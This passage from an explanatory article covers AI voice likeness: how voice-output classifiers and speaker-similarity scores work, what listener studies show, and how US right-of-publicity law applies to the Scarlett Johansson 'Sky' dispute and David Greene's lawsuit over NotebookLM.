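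OpenAI trained GPT-4o on examples in which the ideal answer used the assigned voice. It also added a separate classifier that checked the output as the model produced it and blocked it if the speaker did not match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, including clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. About 96 percent of its alarms were correct in English and 95 percent in other languages, so it sometimes blocked speech that was in the correct voice. OpenAI judged the remaining risk minimal but acknowledged that the model itself could still deviate from the assigned voice.

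The classifier compared the output only with the approved voice. If that voice resembled an actress, as critics said Sky did, output that matched it would still pass.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT‑Live has much less on the subject. It describes checks that can interrupt or end a conversation over unsafe content, but it gives no figures for how reliably the model keeps to its assigned voice and does not mention whether the model still sometimes imitates the user's voice. Outsiders cannot tell from the two cards whether the problem has become rarer.

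A check on the output also works only if the company runs the model on its own servers, because someone who downloads the model can remove the check. Lertpetchpun and colleagues instead altered the model so that, when given a sample of a protected person's voice, it would produce somebody else's. Deleting that person's recordings from the training data is not enough, since these models can clone voices that were never in the data. The alteration worked for up to 15 people, although some output still resembled other people on the protected list. Voices from the training data were harder to suppress than voices outside it. The developer must know in advance whom to protect, so the method cannot prevent accidental resemblances that nobody has noticed yet.

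### A professional manner without a clone

Radio presenters share many habits, such as the slight pause before a guest's name and the falling pitch that closes an item. In recordings of thousands of presenters, these habits appear far more often than any one person's quirks, so a model trained on those recordings will tend to favour them when it predicts the next token. The speaker embedding can supply a timbre from a different source. The resulting voice may then sound like a professional broadcaster without being a clone of any particular one.

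AudioLM provides some evidence that a manner of speaking can stay much the same when the speaker changes. Borsos and colleagues generated several versions of a sentence from the same semantic tokens. The speakers varied widely, but the researchers heard only slight changes in rhythm and intonation.

Developers also push their models towards polished speech. Xiang and colleagues switched to cleaner, more expressive recordings late in training, collected long passages from narration-like settings, and rewarded the model for plausible pauses. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* that models learn more effectively from standard speaking styles, which gives developers another reason to prefer them. None of these experiments covered broadcasters specifically, so applying the findings to radio hosts is an inference, though not a large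 one.

A presenter's speaking habits could pass from one speech model to another even if the second model's developers never had her recordings. For example, a larger speech model generated about 90 percent of Alania-2's 18,195 hours of training speech. The rest came from YouTube recordings that Alania-2's developers sorted into nearly 20,000 speaker clusters.

A presenter who recognises her delivery in an assistant may therefore have noticed a real likeness that nobody intended. An unintended likeness is much less plausible if the assistant has a verbal tic that only she has, or if she supplied most of the expressive speech in the training data, as in the *SelfTTS* example. She may also object that a company trained on her recordings without permission, whether or not the product sounds like her.

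## How similarity between two voices is measured and heard

A presenter who believes an assistant sounds like her can have software compare the two voices or ask people to listen to them. Software is usually better than listeners at telling whether the same person is speaking in both recordings. But if her complaint is that the public mistakes the assistant for her, what people hear is what matters, and software predicts that only moderately well.

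### What the software measures

A speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a speaker embedding. If *x* and *y* are the embeddings of two recordings, their cosine similarity is

$$s=\frac{x\cdot y}{|x|\,|y|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the voices are more alike by the model's measure.

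To get a yes-or-no answer, engineers choose a threshold and treat any two recordings that score above it as the same speaker. A false match occurs when recordings of two different people score above the threshold, and a miss occurs when two recordings of one person score below it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more misses. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the miss rate. A bank that identifies customers by voice would want a threshold higher than this one, while a company checking a new assistant for accidental likenesses would want a lower one.

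*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested eleven models on recordings of 100 public figures, comparing each person with others of the same gender, age bracket and broad accent group. The four most accurate models had equal error rates between 1.5 and 1.9 percent on real recordings, and between 3.0 and 4.6 percent when one recording in each pair was a clone. These rates are very low, but a company that compared a new voice with 10,000 performers of the same type at a false-match rate of 1.5 percent should expect about 150 false matches.

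A similarity score means little unless the reader knows which speaker-recognition model produced it. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that clones made by the speech system F5-TTS scored 0.66 for similarity to the original speakers with one such model and 0.958 with another.

The models also fail to capture much of what makes a voice recognisable. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tried to predict various features of speech from the embeddings of seven widely used models. The embeddings contained a lot of information about average pitch and timbre, but little about speaking rate or how much pitch and loudness varied. An impressionist who captured only a star's rhythm might therefore get a low similarity score and still convince listeners.

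Clip length and audio filtering can affect the similarity score even when the speaker is the same. Carbonneau and colleagues divided each speaker's clips into short and long ones and tested whether the models could distinguish the two groups. Since the same person spoke in both, the error rate should have been 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, but it was between 30 and 39 percent. They also applied a common filter that changes the balance of high and low frequencies without changing who the speaker seems to be. One model, Resemblyzer, separated the filtered clips from the originals with an error rate of 7 percent or less, almost as if they came from different people.

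### Why a score is not a probability

A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 percent chance that the same person is speaking. To work out that chance, one needs to know how often such a score occurs for one speaker and for two, and how likely a match was before the test:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid s)}{P(\text{different}\mid s)}=\frac{p(s\mid\text{same})}{p(s\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

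Suppose a similarity score is 50 times as common when two recordings come from the same person as when they come from different people. If, before the test, each of 1,000 people was equally likely to be the speaker, the odds after the test that it is the suspect are 50 to 999, a probability of about 5 percent. If investigators had already found an invoice for the suspect's recordings, the same score would leave very little doubt.

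Engineers can fit a formula that converts similarity scores into probabilities, but a formula fitted to real recordings may not work on synthetic speech. Tang and Groh's formula overestimated how often listeners would hear high-scoring synthetic voices as the same person.

Even a correct probability that the same person speaks in both recordings would not settle most disputes about soundalikes. An unknown actor who naturally sounds like a star can get a high score even though nobody copied the star. The program receives only the audio, so it would give the same score whether a company hired that actor for the likeness or never noticed it.

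### The tests of Sky

At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University compared ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of Scarlett Johansson and around 600 other professional actresses. The researchers took Sky's speech from OpenAI's May 2024 demonstrations and measured its similarity to the actresses' voices with several AI models. NPR reported that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98 percent of the other actresses' voices were.

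About a dozen of the 600 actresses, or 2 percent, were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. The 98 percent figure is presumably rounded, so the number could be anywhere from 9 to 15. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than Johansson.

Two percent is roughly the chance that an actress picked at random from this group would be as close to Sky as Johansson was, not the chance that the likeness was a coincidence. Johansson was not a random pick, because listeners named her for sounding like Sky after in effect searching through every famous woman they could remember. Had they thought of Hathaway instead, the laboratory could have produced an equally striking figure for her. OpenAI did not choose Sky's actress at random either. About 400 people answered its casting call. If half of them were women, and those women were comparable to the laboratory's actresses, about four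 would have been as close to Johansson's voice as Sky was.

The laboratory also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's and that Johansson's voice was slightly breathier. Sky's delivery was more expressive than Johansson's performance in *Her* and much more expressive than her ordinary speech. The two voices implied vocal tracts of identical length, though many women of similar build must share that length.

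Two companies that sell tools for detecting fake voices also compared the voices. DeepMedia found no evidence of a match, and its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, considered it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024). He added that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it used. Resemble AI's *Analysis of the Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI Sky AI Voice Controversy* found the two voices very similar but distinguishable. These findings are compatible with the university's, since a woman's voice can be among the dozen closest of 600 and still be clearly different. All three analyses count against cloning, but they can't show whether OpenAI liked Sky because of the resemblance.

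### The score in David Greene's complaint

David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026 over NotebookLM, a tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. He says the male host imitates him. Google says it based the voice on a professional actor it hired.

Greene's *Complaint* (2026) cites an unnamed forensic software company that reported 53 to 60 percent confidence that Google had trained its software on Greene's voice. This "confidence" is evidently cosine similarity multiplied by 100. The company's scale runs from −100 to 100 percent, and an exhibit to the complaint lists the underlying results from four models as 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. Many readers will take the reported figure to mean slightly better than even odds, but it cannot be a probability because the scale includes negative values.

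The company compared the NotebookLM voice with recordings of Greene from *Morning Edition* and his later programme *Left, Right & Center*. It regards a score above 50 percent as relatively strong evidence that two voices belong to the same speaker, but the complaint gives no error rates for that threshold. As a control, the company compared NotebookLM's hosts with a few other NPR presenters. The highest of these scores was 0.35, for A Martínez, and most were below 0.2.

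This is reasonable evidence that the synthetic host sounds more like Greene than like those presenters. But there were only a few of them, and the company doesn't seem to have looked for the presenters most likely to sound like the host. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) provide a better control in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used TitaNet, one of the models in Greene's exhibit, to match each of 220 recorded Americans with the most similar voice among the other 219. The average score of these closest pairs was 0.6, the same as TitaNet's score for Greene and the NotebookLM host. The speakers were all reading the same sentence, which may have raised the scores a little. Still, if an ordinary person can score 0.6 with a stranger among 219 others, Greene could plausibly do so with an actor he has never met.

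The agreement between the four models is weaker evidence than it seems, because such models tend to make the same mistakes. Across Tang and Groh's 9,800 pairs of recordings, the scores of any two speaker-recognition models correlated at between 0.73 and 0.96. Those models included TitaNet and others from WeSpeaker and SpeechBrain, which also appear in Greene's exhibit.

Deliberate clones usually score higher than the NotebookLM host did. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* describes clones that doctors made for patients about to lose much of their tongue to surgery. The clones averaged 0.81 with ECAPA-TDNN, a type of model that SpeechBrain distributes, but one scored only 0.50. If the forensic company used that type of model, its SpeechBrain score of 0.53 would be low for a clone but would not rule one out.

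The company's chief executive nevertheless wrote that it was his "confident opinion" that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice. The scores don't support that much confidence. A model trained on Greene's broadcasts could sound nothing like him, and a model trained without them could sound just like him because Google's actor does. But the scores may also understate the likeness his colleagues noticed, because Greene complains largely about the host's cadence and mannerisms, which the models that produced the scores mostly don't measure.

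### What listeners hear

Barrington and colleagues also tested people. They cloned the voices of all 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention that some of the voices were synthetic. Tang and Groh ran a similar experiment with clones made by another company, Cartesia, and collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners. The table gives the share of "same person" answers.

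| What listeners compared | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's experiment was not an exact replication, but its results fall in the same order. Their clones look much less convincing, but listeners also heard two real recordings of one person as different people 31 percent of the time. Tang and Groh took their recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, and people sound different on different occasions. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one project, which probably made their voices easier to match.

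Barrington and colleagues paired each speaker with the most similar other voice, at an average TitaNet score of 0.6, yet the typical listener rarely took the two for one person (the 11 percent in the table). A score like Greene's therefore doesn't show that most strangers would confuse him with the NotebookLM host.

In Tang and Groh's study, Resemblyzer best predicted listeners' answers, accounting for 61 percent of the variation that any model could have predicted. It did so despite an equal error rate of 12 percent at identifying who was really speaking, and the models that were best at identifying speakers did no better at predicting what people heard. On average, listeners agreed with the majority of the others only 73 percent of the time.

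The researchers also had Cartesia mix pairs of voices, which made a likeness less obvious but did not remove it. When the two people contributed about equally, listeners heard the mixture as a given contributor 37 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for an unmixed clone made the same way.

Whether a voice sounds like a particular person is a different question from whether it sounds human. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, studied the second with 40 human voices, 40 clones of them and 40 voices that ElevenLabs had invented. In one experiment, 50 British listeners called 62 percent of the human voices human, and 58 percent of the clones. Researchers often summarise such results as

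$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of human voices that a listener calls human, *F* is the share of synthetic voices that the listener calls human, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A *d′* of zero means that the listener cannot tell them apart. Here it averaged 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. Listeners did much better with the invented voices, calling only 41 percent of them human.

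### Friends, fans and strangers

Someone who doesn't know the speaker can compare two clips only with each other, and may mistake an ordinary change of mood or pitch for a change of speaker. A friend can also compare them with years of memories of how the person sounds when shouting, whispering or suffering from a cold. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) report in *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* that the brain also represents personally familiar voices more distinctly.

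Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, based a small experiment on Barrington and colleagues' study. Seventeen Mandarin speakers heard real and synthetic versions of the voices of two people they knew and two they did not. They answered faster for the people they knew and rated pairs of those voices as less alike, at 3.56 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.93 for the strangers. The researchers suggest that familiarity made the listeners stricter. But the experiment used only four people's voices, so the difference may just reflect which people were chosen.

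Fans are probably somewhere in between. They may have listened to a star for hundreds of hours, but mostly in performances, so a voice that sounds like her in one famous role can remind them of her even if her sister would find it unconvincing. This may be why Sky reminded so many people of Johansson in *Her*. It does not explain Johansson's statement that her closest friends could not tell the difference, since friends should be hard to fool. However, she didn't say how they had listened or what they knew beforehand.

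What listeners know beforehand can strongly affect whether they hear a resemblance. People asked "Does this sound like Scarlett Johansson?" may listen for similarities, such as a husky tone, and overlook differences. Sam Altman's "her" post gave a similar cue to everyone who read it before watching the demonstration. None of the experiments above tested this kind of suggestion directly, but Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81 percent of the time when they heard them alongside invented voices and 62 percent of the time alongside clones. If the surrounding voices can change people's judgments that much, a famous name probably can too.

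An unprompted reaction is therefore better evidence. Greene learned of NotebookLM when a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice, but now he says Google stole it*. Mike Pesca, another former NPR colleague, said he thought of Greene the first time he heard the host. These reactions are stronger evidence than that of Greene's wife, because he played her the voice himself. But people who notice no likeness don't report it, and some users thought the podcast sounded like the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or *Armchair Expert*, which the actor Dax Shepard co-hosts.

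### A fair listening test

A good test for a dispute like Greene's would recruit listeners who might use the product, excluding his friends, Google's employees and anyone who has heard about the lawsuit. An independent laboratory would run the test after both sides had agreed on the recordings, the questions and the method of analysis.

The laboratory would need recordings of the disputed voice, Greene, the actor Google says it hired, and perhaps ten other male presenters of similar age and accent, including those who sound most like the disputed voice. All the clips should have similar length, loudness and sound quality, and none should mention a programme or subject connected with Greene. The audio exhibits in his complaint don't meet this last condition, because they pair excerpts from his show with NotebookLM's summaries of those excerpts.

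Each listener would hear either the disputed voice or a control voice from another presenter, then answer an open question: "Does this remind you of anyone, and if so, whom?" If 12 percent of those who heard the disputed voice named Greene, compared with 1 percent of those who heard a control voice, that would be strong evidence of a recognisable likeness, even if most listeners named nobody. At the end, the laboratory would play a real clip of Greene to find out which listeners know his voice, since the others could not have recognised him.

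A separate group of listeners would hear pairs of clips in random order and say whether the same person was speaking, without being told the speakers' names or that some voices were synthetic. The pairs would include Greene with the disputed voice, Greene with himself on another day, and Greene with each of the other presenters. Tang and Groh's results suggest that if listeners answered "same" 60 percent of the time for Greene and the disputed voice, the disputed voice would be about as close to his as a typical deliberate clone. At 25 percent, it would be no closer than the voice of another man of the same type. With 300 listeners answering once per pair, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Some listeners say "same" much more readily than others, so each should also judge control pairs.

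The laboratory should repeat the test with the synthetic host reading something dull, such as a list of ingredients. If the resemblance disappeared without the banter and the "uhhs", it would come mainly from the delivery, which many radio presenters share. If it remained, it would be more specific to Greene's voice. Either way, the test would measure only how listeners hear the voice. To find out whether Google copied Greene, a court would need the actor's recordings, the training data and the messages of the people who chose the voice.

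## When imitating a voice is unlawful in the United States

Sounding like somebody else is legal in the United States, and earning money from it usually is too, but a company can break the law by deliberately imitating a well-known voice to sell something. The rule comes from the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. This is mostly state law, so it varies by state. The leading cases on voices apply the law of California, where OpenAI and Google have their headquarters.

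California protects identity through a statute, Civil Code § 3344, and a separate common-law right that its judges developed. Under the common-law right, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. It was unclear whether imitating a voice counted as using an identity until Bette Midler sued over a car commercial.

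### Midler v. Ford

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars. Each commercial used a popular song from the 1970s, and the agency wanted the original singers. Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he heard that the job was a commercial, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years. It told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance". The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial neither named nor showed Midler. But several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her, and Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

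The trial judge in *Midler v. Ford* compared the defendants' conduct to that of the average thief but found no law against it. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, disagreed in 1988. Judge John Noonan wrote that a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face. Ford's advertising agency had tried to hire Bette Midler before it hired a substitute, which showed that her identity was valuable to the agency.

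The court held only that a seller commits a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue, when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It declined to say that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful. The decision allowed Midler to go to trial. The trial judge dropped Ford from the case, and in 1989 a jury awarded her $400,000 from Young & Rubicam.

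Midler won under the common law, not § 3344. That statute covers anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" to advertise or sell without consent, as quoted in *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Motion to Remand* (2026). The Ninth Circuit read "voice" to mean the person's actual voice, and the voice in the commercial belonged to Hedwig, who had agreed to sing. The court read "likeness" to mean a visual image, so that term didn't help Midler either. But the legislature had added the statute's remedies to any others, so Midler could still rely on the common law.

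This reading makes it hard to say how the statute applies to AI. An advertiser uses Midler's voice by playing an old recording of her, but not by hiring Hedwig to imitate her. A voice clone depends on recordings of the real person but may contain no sound she made. A company could call the clone an imitation, and the person copied could answer that a system built from recordings of her to reproduce her voice uses her voice in any ordinary sense. Her argument seems stronger, and in *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) a federal court in New York accepted a similar argument under that state's comparable law.

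The financial consequences also differ under the statute. A successful plaintiff receives $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the defendant's profits from the use. However, the losing side must pay the winner's legal fees, which could deter someone whose voice has little market value from suing.

### Waits v. Frito-Lay

Tom Waits, a singer with a famously gravelly voice, had publicly refused to do commercials. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke took inspiration from his song "Step Right Up", which mocks salesmen's patter, for a radio commercial advertising a new flavour of Frito-Lay's Doritos. The agency auditioned Stephen Carter, a musician who had perfected an imitation of Waits, and the likeness astonished its staff. During the recording, a worried producer asked Carter to tone the imitation down, but nobody liked the result. The agency then recorded an alternative with another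 singer and warned Frito-Lay of the legal risk, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's version.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's award to Waits of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. The compensation consisted of $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for injury to his feelings and $75,000 for damage to his goodwill, professional standing and future publicity value. The jury could award punitive damages because the companies had known of the risk and gone ahead.

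The jury had also awarded Waits $100,000 under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, because listeners might have thought he was endorsing Doritos. The Ninth Circuit agreed that he could bring this claim but threw out the award because it would have compensated him twice. Of the claims in these cases, false endorsement comes closest to protecting listeners, although any damages go to the celebrity.

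On appeal, the court defined the elements of the Midler test more precisely. A voice is distinctive if it has qualities that identify it with a particular singer. Frito-Lay wanted a rule that a singer is not widely known if only his own fans, or fans of one kind of music, recognise him. The court refused because this would have excluded many popular singers who were not superstars. It said that fame is relative and that damages can reflect how famous the singer is.

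The trial judge had also told the jury that the imitation had to be close enough to make people familiar with Waits's voice believe he was performing. It was not enough for listeners to be reminded of Waits or to think the singer sounded like him. The Ninth Circuit approved of this instruction, partly because it stopped the jury from holding the companies liable for copying only his style.

### White v. Samsung

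In *White v. Samsung* (1992), Vanna White, who turned the letters on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued over an advertisement for Samsung video recorders. It showed a robot in a blonde wig, evening gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the show, and the joke was that the robot had replaced her. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under § 3344, but it allowed her common-law claim to proceed because the advertisement as a whole evoked her identity. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

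Greene relies on this decision to argue that AI makes no difference to the right of publicity. The court wrote that a company can appropriate an identity by any means, and those means would include a speech model.

Judge Arthur Alarcón dissented from the common-law ruling. He argued that nobody could have mistaken the robot for White and that many women have blonde hair and wear evening gowns. Only the game board pointed to White, he said, and it was part of the show, not her identity. When the full court refused to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that his colleagues had made it unlawful for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity. He argued that creative people always build on what came before, so giving celebrities control over everything that evokes them leaves less for everyone else to use. He also thought the decision left too little room for parody.

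The Ninth Circuit decided both *Waits* and *White* in the summer of 1992, and the two are hard to reconcile. Suppose a company gives an assistant a film star's rhythm and phrasing but a quite different timbre. Few listeners would believe the star was speaking, so she would probably lose under the jury instruction in *Waits*. She might still win under *White* because the assistant evokes her.

### Greene v. Google

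David Greene, the former *Morning Edition* host, sued over NotebookLM's male host in a California state court on January 23, 2026. He brought claims under § 3344 and the common-law right of publicity, as well as for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

Greene alleges that Google trained its software on recordings of his voice. He also alleges that, whatever method Google used, it deliberately made the host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners believed it was him. The second allegation could stand even if Google never trained on his recordings.

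He says that Google used the voice as NotebookLM's default and in product demonstrations and a podcast feature for Spotify's end-of-year summaries. He contrasts Google with Speechify, a text-to-speech company that signed licences with Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. According to the complaint, the synthetic host competes with his own programmes and makes other companies less likely to license his voice.

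Greene wants Google to delete his data and withdraw any product that relies on it. He also asks for statutory damages for every podcast that users generate, of which there have been millions. At $750 each, one million podcasts would cost Google $750 million. He is unlikely to get damages for each podcast, because in *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a California appeals court allowed only a single payment of $750 to a man whose name a company had put on about 14,000 certificates without permission.

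The complaint has little direct evidence of intent. It argues that the resemblance cannot be an accident, given Greene's long career. It quotes a Poynter Institute article that compared the host to him by name, which helps his case. But it also quotes a travel-technology site that compared the host's flow and cadence to "your typical NPR explainer". That description fits a style many presenters share at least as well as it fits an imitation of Greene.

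PC Gamer's *A radio host is suing Google for an AI-generated voice* reports that Google calls the allegations baseless. If Google based the voice on a paid actor's, as it says, Greene's claim under § 3344 is weak, because *Midler* read the statute to cover only the use of a person's actual voice, and the voice used would be the actor's. The common-law claim could survive, because Midler's did even though Young & Rubicam had also paid a professional.

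Greene argued in *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Reply in Support of Motion to Remand* (2026) that Google's use of an actor makes his case "open-and-shut" under *Midler*. That goes too far, because Young & Rubicam told Hedwig to sound like Midler, and Greene's complaint describes no such instruction to Google's actor.

### Why Google wanted a copyright case

On March 2, Google (2026) moved the lawsuit to federal court. It argued that all four claims were really about copying recordings of Greene's voice, so the federal Copyright Act preempted, or overrode, the state laws he relied on.

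The dispute over whether copyright law replaced Greene's state-law claims affected which court would hear the case and could also have decided its outcome. Copyright protects a particular recording but allows other people to imitate its sounds as closely as they like. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* describes a ruling that copyright does not cover "imperfect mimicry", even when a company uses advanced technology to produce it. Greene also may not own the copyright in all his broadcasts. Under copyright law alone, he could therefore have lost even with proof that Google had deliberately imitated him.

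The Ninth Circuit uses a two-part test to decide whether copyright law preempts a state-law claim. The subject of the claim must fall within copyright's subject matter, and the right asserted must be equivalent to one of a copyright owner's rights. Two cases show how the first part works. In *Laws v. Sony* (2006), the singer Debra Laws objected to a sample of her recording in a Jennifer Lopez song. Sony had licensed the recording, and her claim concerned its use, so copyright law preempted it. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company bought a photograph of some surfers and put it in a catalogue. The surfers' claim survived because they objected to the use of their names and faces to sell clothes, and copyright does not protect names or faces.

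Greene asked the federal court to send his case back to state court and to put Google's motion to dismiss on hold in the meantime. In May, Judge Charles Breyer refused to put the motion on hold, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer agrees with Google and denies stay of its motion* (2026) reported. But on July 23 he returned the case to the state court without deciding the motion.

In *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), Judge Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Greene's claims concern what NotebookLM produces, and that any copying of recordings was only a means to that end. He reasoned that a recording can contain an entire vocal performance but not an entire voice, because the same person can always say something else. Google objected that *Midler* involved a human mimic. Breyer answered that its rule covers imitation in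 general, and called Greene's claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor."

Breyer was comparing the kind of claim, not the strength of the evidence. Google had to prove that the case belonged in federal court, and the law required him to resolve any doubt in Greene's favour. He also noted that copyright would preempt the unfair-competition claim to the extent that it rested on copying alone. Greene therefore has good reason to focus on how the synthetic host sounds, since objecting only to the use of his broadcasts as training data looks much more like a copyright claim.

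Boies Schiller Flexner, Greene's law firm, believes the order is among the first of its kind involving AI. The order's reasoning would help other people with similar complaints, because a company could not turn a dispute over an imitated voice into a copyright case just by pointing out that the voice came from a model trained on recordings.

### What the state court has decided

Google then tried to end the case in state court with a demurrer, an argument that a complaint states no valid legal claim even if every fact it alleges is true. A California judge overruled it, so Google must now respond to the allegations, as Coats reported on October 29 in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026).

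A judge considering a demurrer assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Greene still has to prove his case. The ruling does not establish that Google trained on his broadcasts, that it asked its actor to sound like him, or even that the two voices are especially alike.

Greene should have little trouble showing that he is famous enough, since he co-hosted a national news programme for years and *Waits* does not require that everybody know him. Google plainly uses the host to attract customers, since NotebookLM's audio feature is part of both a free product and a paid subscription. It is harder for Greene to show that his voice is distinctive, because a jury might hear a good public-radio voice that could belong to several people.

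The hardest element to prove is deliberate imitation. If a Google employee asked for "somebody like David Greene", the case would closely resemble Midler's. If Google chose the actor and nobody noticed a resemblance until Greene's colleagues later pointed it out, his claim would be weak even if many listeners confused the voices.

The state court also does not have to follow *Midler*. Federal judges were interpreting California law in that case, and California's own courts have final authority over what that law means. A state appeals court may well find the reasoning persuasive, but it could narrow the rule or extend it to a company that did not intend to imitate anyone.

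### Applying the test to Sky

Scarlett Johansson could have made a similar claim over ChatGPT's Sky voice. Section 3344 would probably not have helped her, since the voice belonged to another actress, so she would have needed to rely on the common law.

Scarlett Johansson's voice is widely known. The court in *Midler* referred to a professional singer, but it is hard to see why an actor whose voice was essential to *Her* should have less protection. White's claim against Samsung did not depend on her singing, or even speaking, either.

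OpenAI could contest whether Johansson's voice is distinctive, since about a dozen actresses in the Arizona State University comparison had voices at least as close to Sky's as hers. A low, slightly breathy woman's voice is much more common than Waits's growl. Johansson could reply that a journalist compared Sky to her as soon as OpenAI released it, which suggests at least some listeners associate that sound with her.

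How closely Sky resembled Johansson's voice is also open to dispute. If a jury believed the friends who could not tell the voices apart, their testimony could satisfy the instruction in *Waits*. But many people who watched the May 2024 demonstration may have thought of the film without believing that Johansson had recorded the voice. Reminding listeners of her may be enough under *White*, but it is not enough under *Waits*.

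OpenAI's best defence is that it did not deliberately imitate Johansson, since it hired Sky's actress before approaching Johansson and the actress spoke in her natural voice. Johansson would have had to argue that hiring someone because she sounds like a star is a way of imitating the star. That argument is sound in principle, because an advertiser who searches for a double has the same purpose as one who coaches a singer to sound like the star. But Johansson would still have needed evidence that OpenAI chose the actress because she sounded like her.

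Altman's "her" post is more useful as evidence about the demonstration than about the casting. A jury could conclude from it that by May 2024 OpenAI was exploiting a likeness it had found by accident. It is unsettled whether exploiting an accidental likeness counts as deliberate imitation, because the companies in *Midler* and *Waits* intended the resemblance from the start.

Johansson would have had little trouble proving the commercial element, because OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and used Sky to present a new model to the public. Her claim would probably have survived an early motion to dismiss, but without internal messages that mentioned her, she could easily have lost at trial.

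### People who naturally sound like a star

A rule against imitation can also harm performers whose natural voices resemble a star's. Before Tracy-Locke hired Carter, the commercial's musical director warned him that he probably would not get the job because he sounded too much like Waits. Carter had worked on the resemblance, but a cautious company might be just as wary of an actor who was born with it, since it can avoid all legal risk by hiring someone else. As more stars' voices are protected, more unknown performers face this problem.

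The requirement of deliberate imitation is meant to protect actors who happen to sound like someone famous. A company that hires such an actor for her own qualities does not break the rule in *Midler*, however close the resemblance. Midler and Waits also sued the companies, not the singers. But a company that has done nothing wrong may still have to pay lawyers to show it, so the requirement protects these actors less in practice than it does in law.

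A New York court considered a visual version of this problem in *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984). Dior's advertisement included Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked very much like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The judge stopped the advertisement and said that Reynolds could still use her resemblance at parties, on television and in drama, but not to help an advertiser suggest that Onassis had taken part.

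The same approach would let a soundalike narrate audiobooks or voice an assistant, as long as the company did not use her to evoke the star. This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives the soundalike no control over her employer's conduct. The actress who voiced Sky, for example, could not have stopped Altman from posting "her". A fair rule would therefore restrict how a company promotes a voice before restricting who may supply it. OpenAI could have kept the actress without referring to the film *Her*.

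### Free speech and ownership of a style

Impressionists, satirists and film-makers need to be able to imitate famous people without permission. Section 3344 exempts uses in news and public affairs, and the First Amendment limits the right of publicity more broadly. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), a case about drawings of the Three Stooges, California's Supreme Court tested whether the artist had added enough creative expression to turn a celebrity's likeness into something new. A comedian who imitates a politician to mock him would normally pass this test.

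Google could argue that NotebookLM's podcasts are new works, since each one discusses a different user's documents. That argument might fail under the reasoning in *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011). Activision had put realistic versions of the band No Doubt into a video game, where they could perform songs the band had never chosen. A California appeals court found that the game's other creative elements did not transform the band members, because they were still doing what had made them famous. Similarly, if NotebookLM's host really is an imitation of Greene, a radio host, the imitation is still hosting programmes.

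Kozinski's worry about ownership applies more strongly in Greene's case, because Greene's objection is partly about a manner of speaking that many radio presenters share. If he could claim that manner as his own, he might be able to stop a human colleague from speaking the same way.

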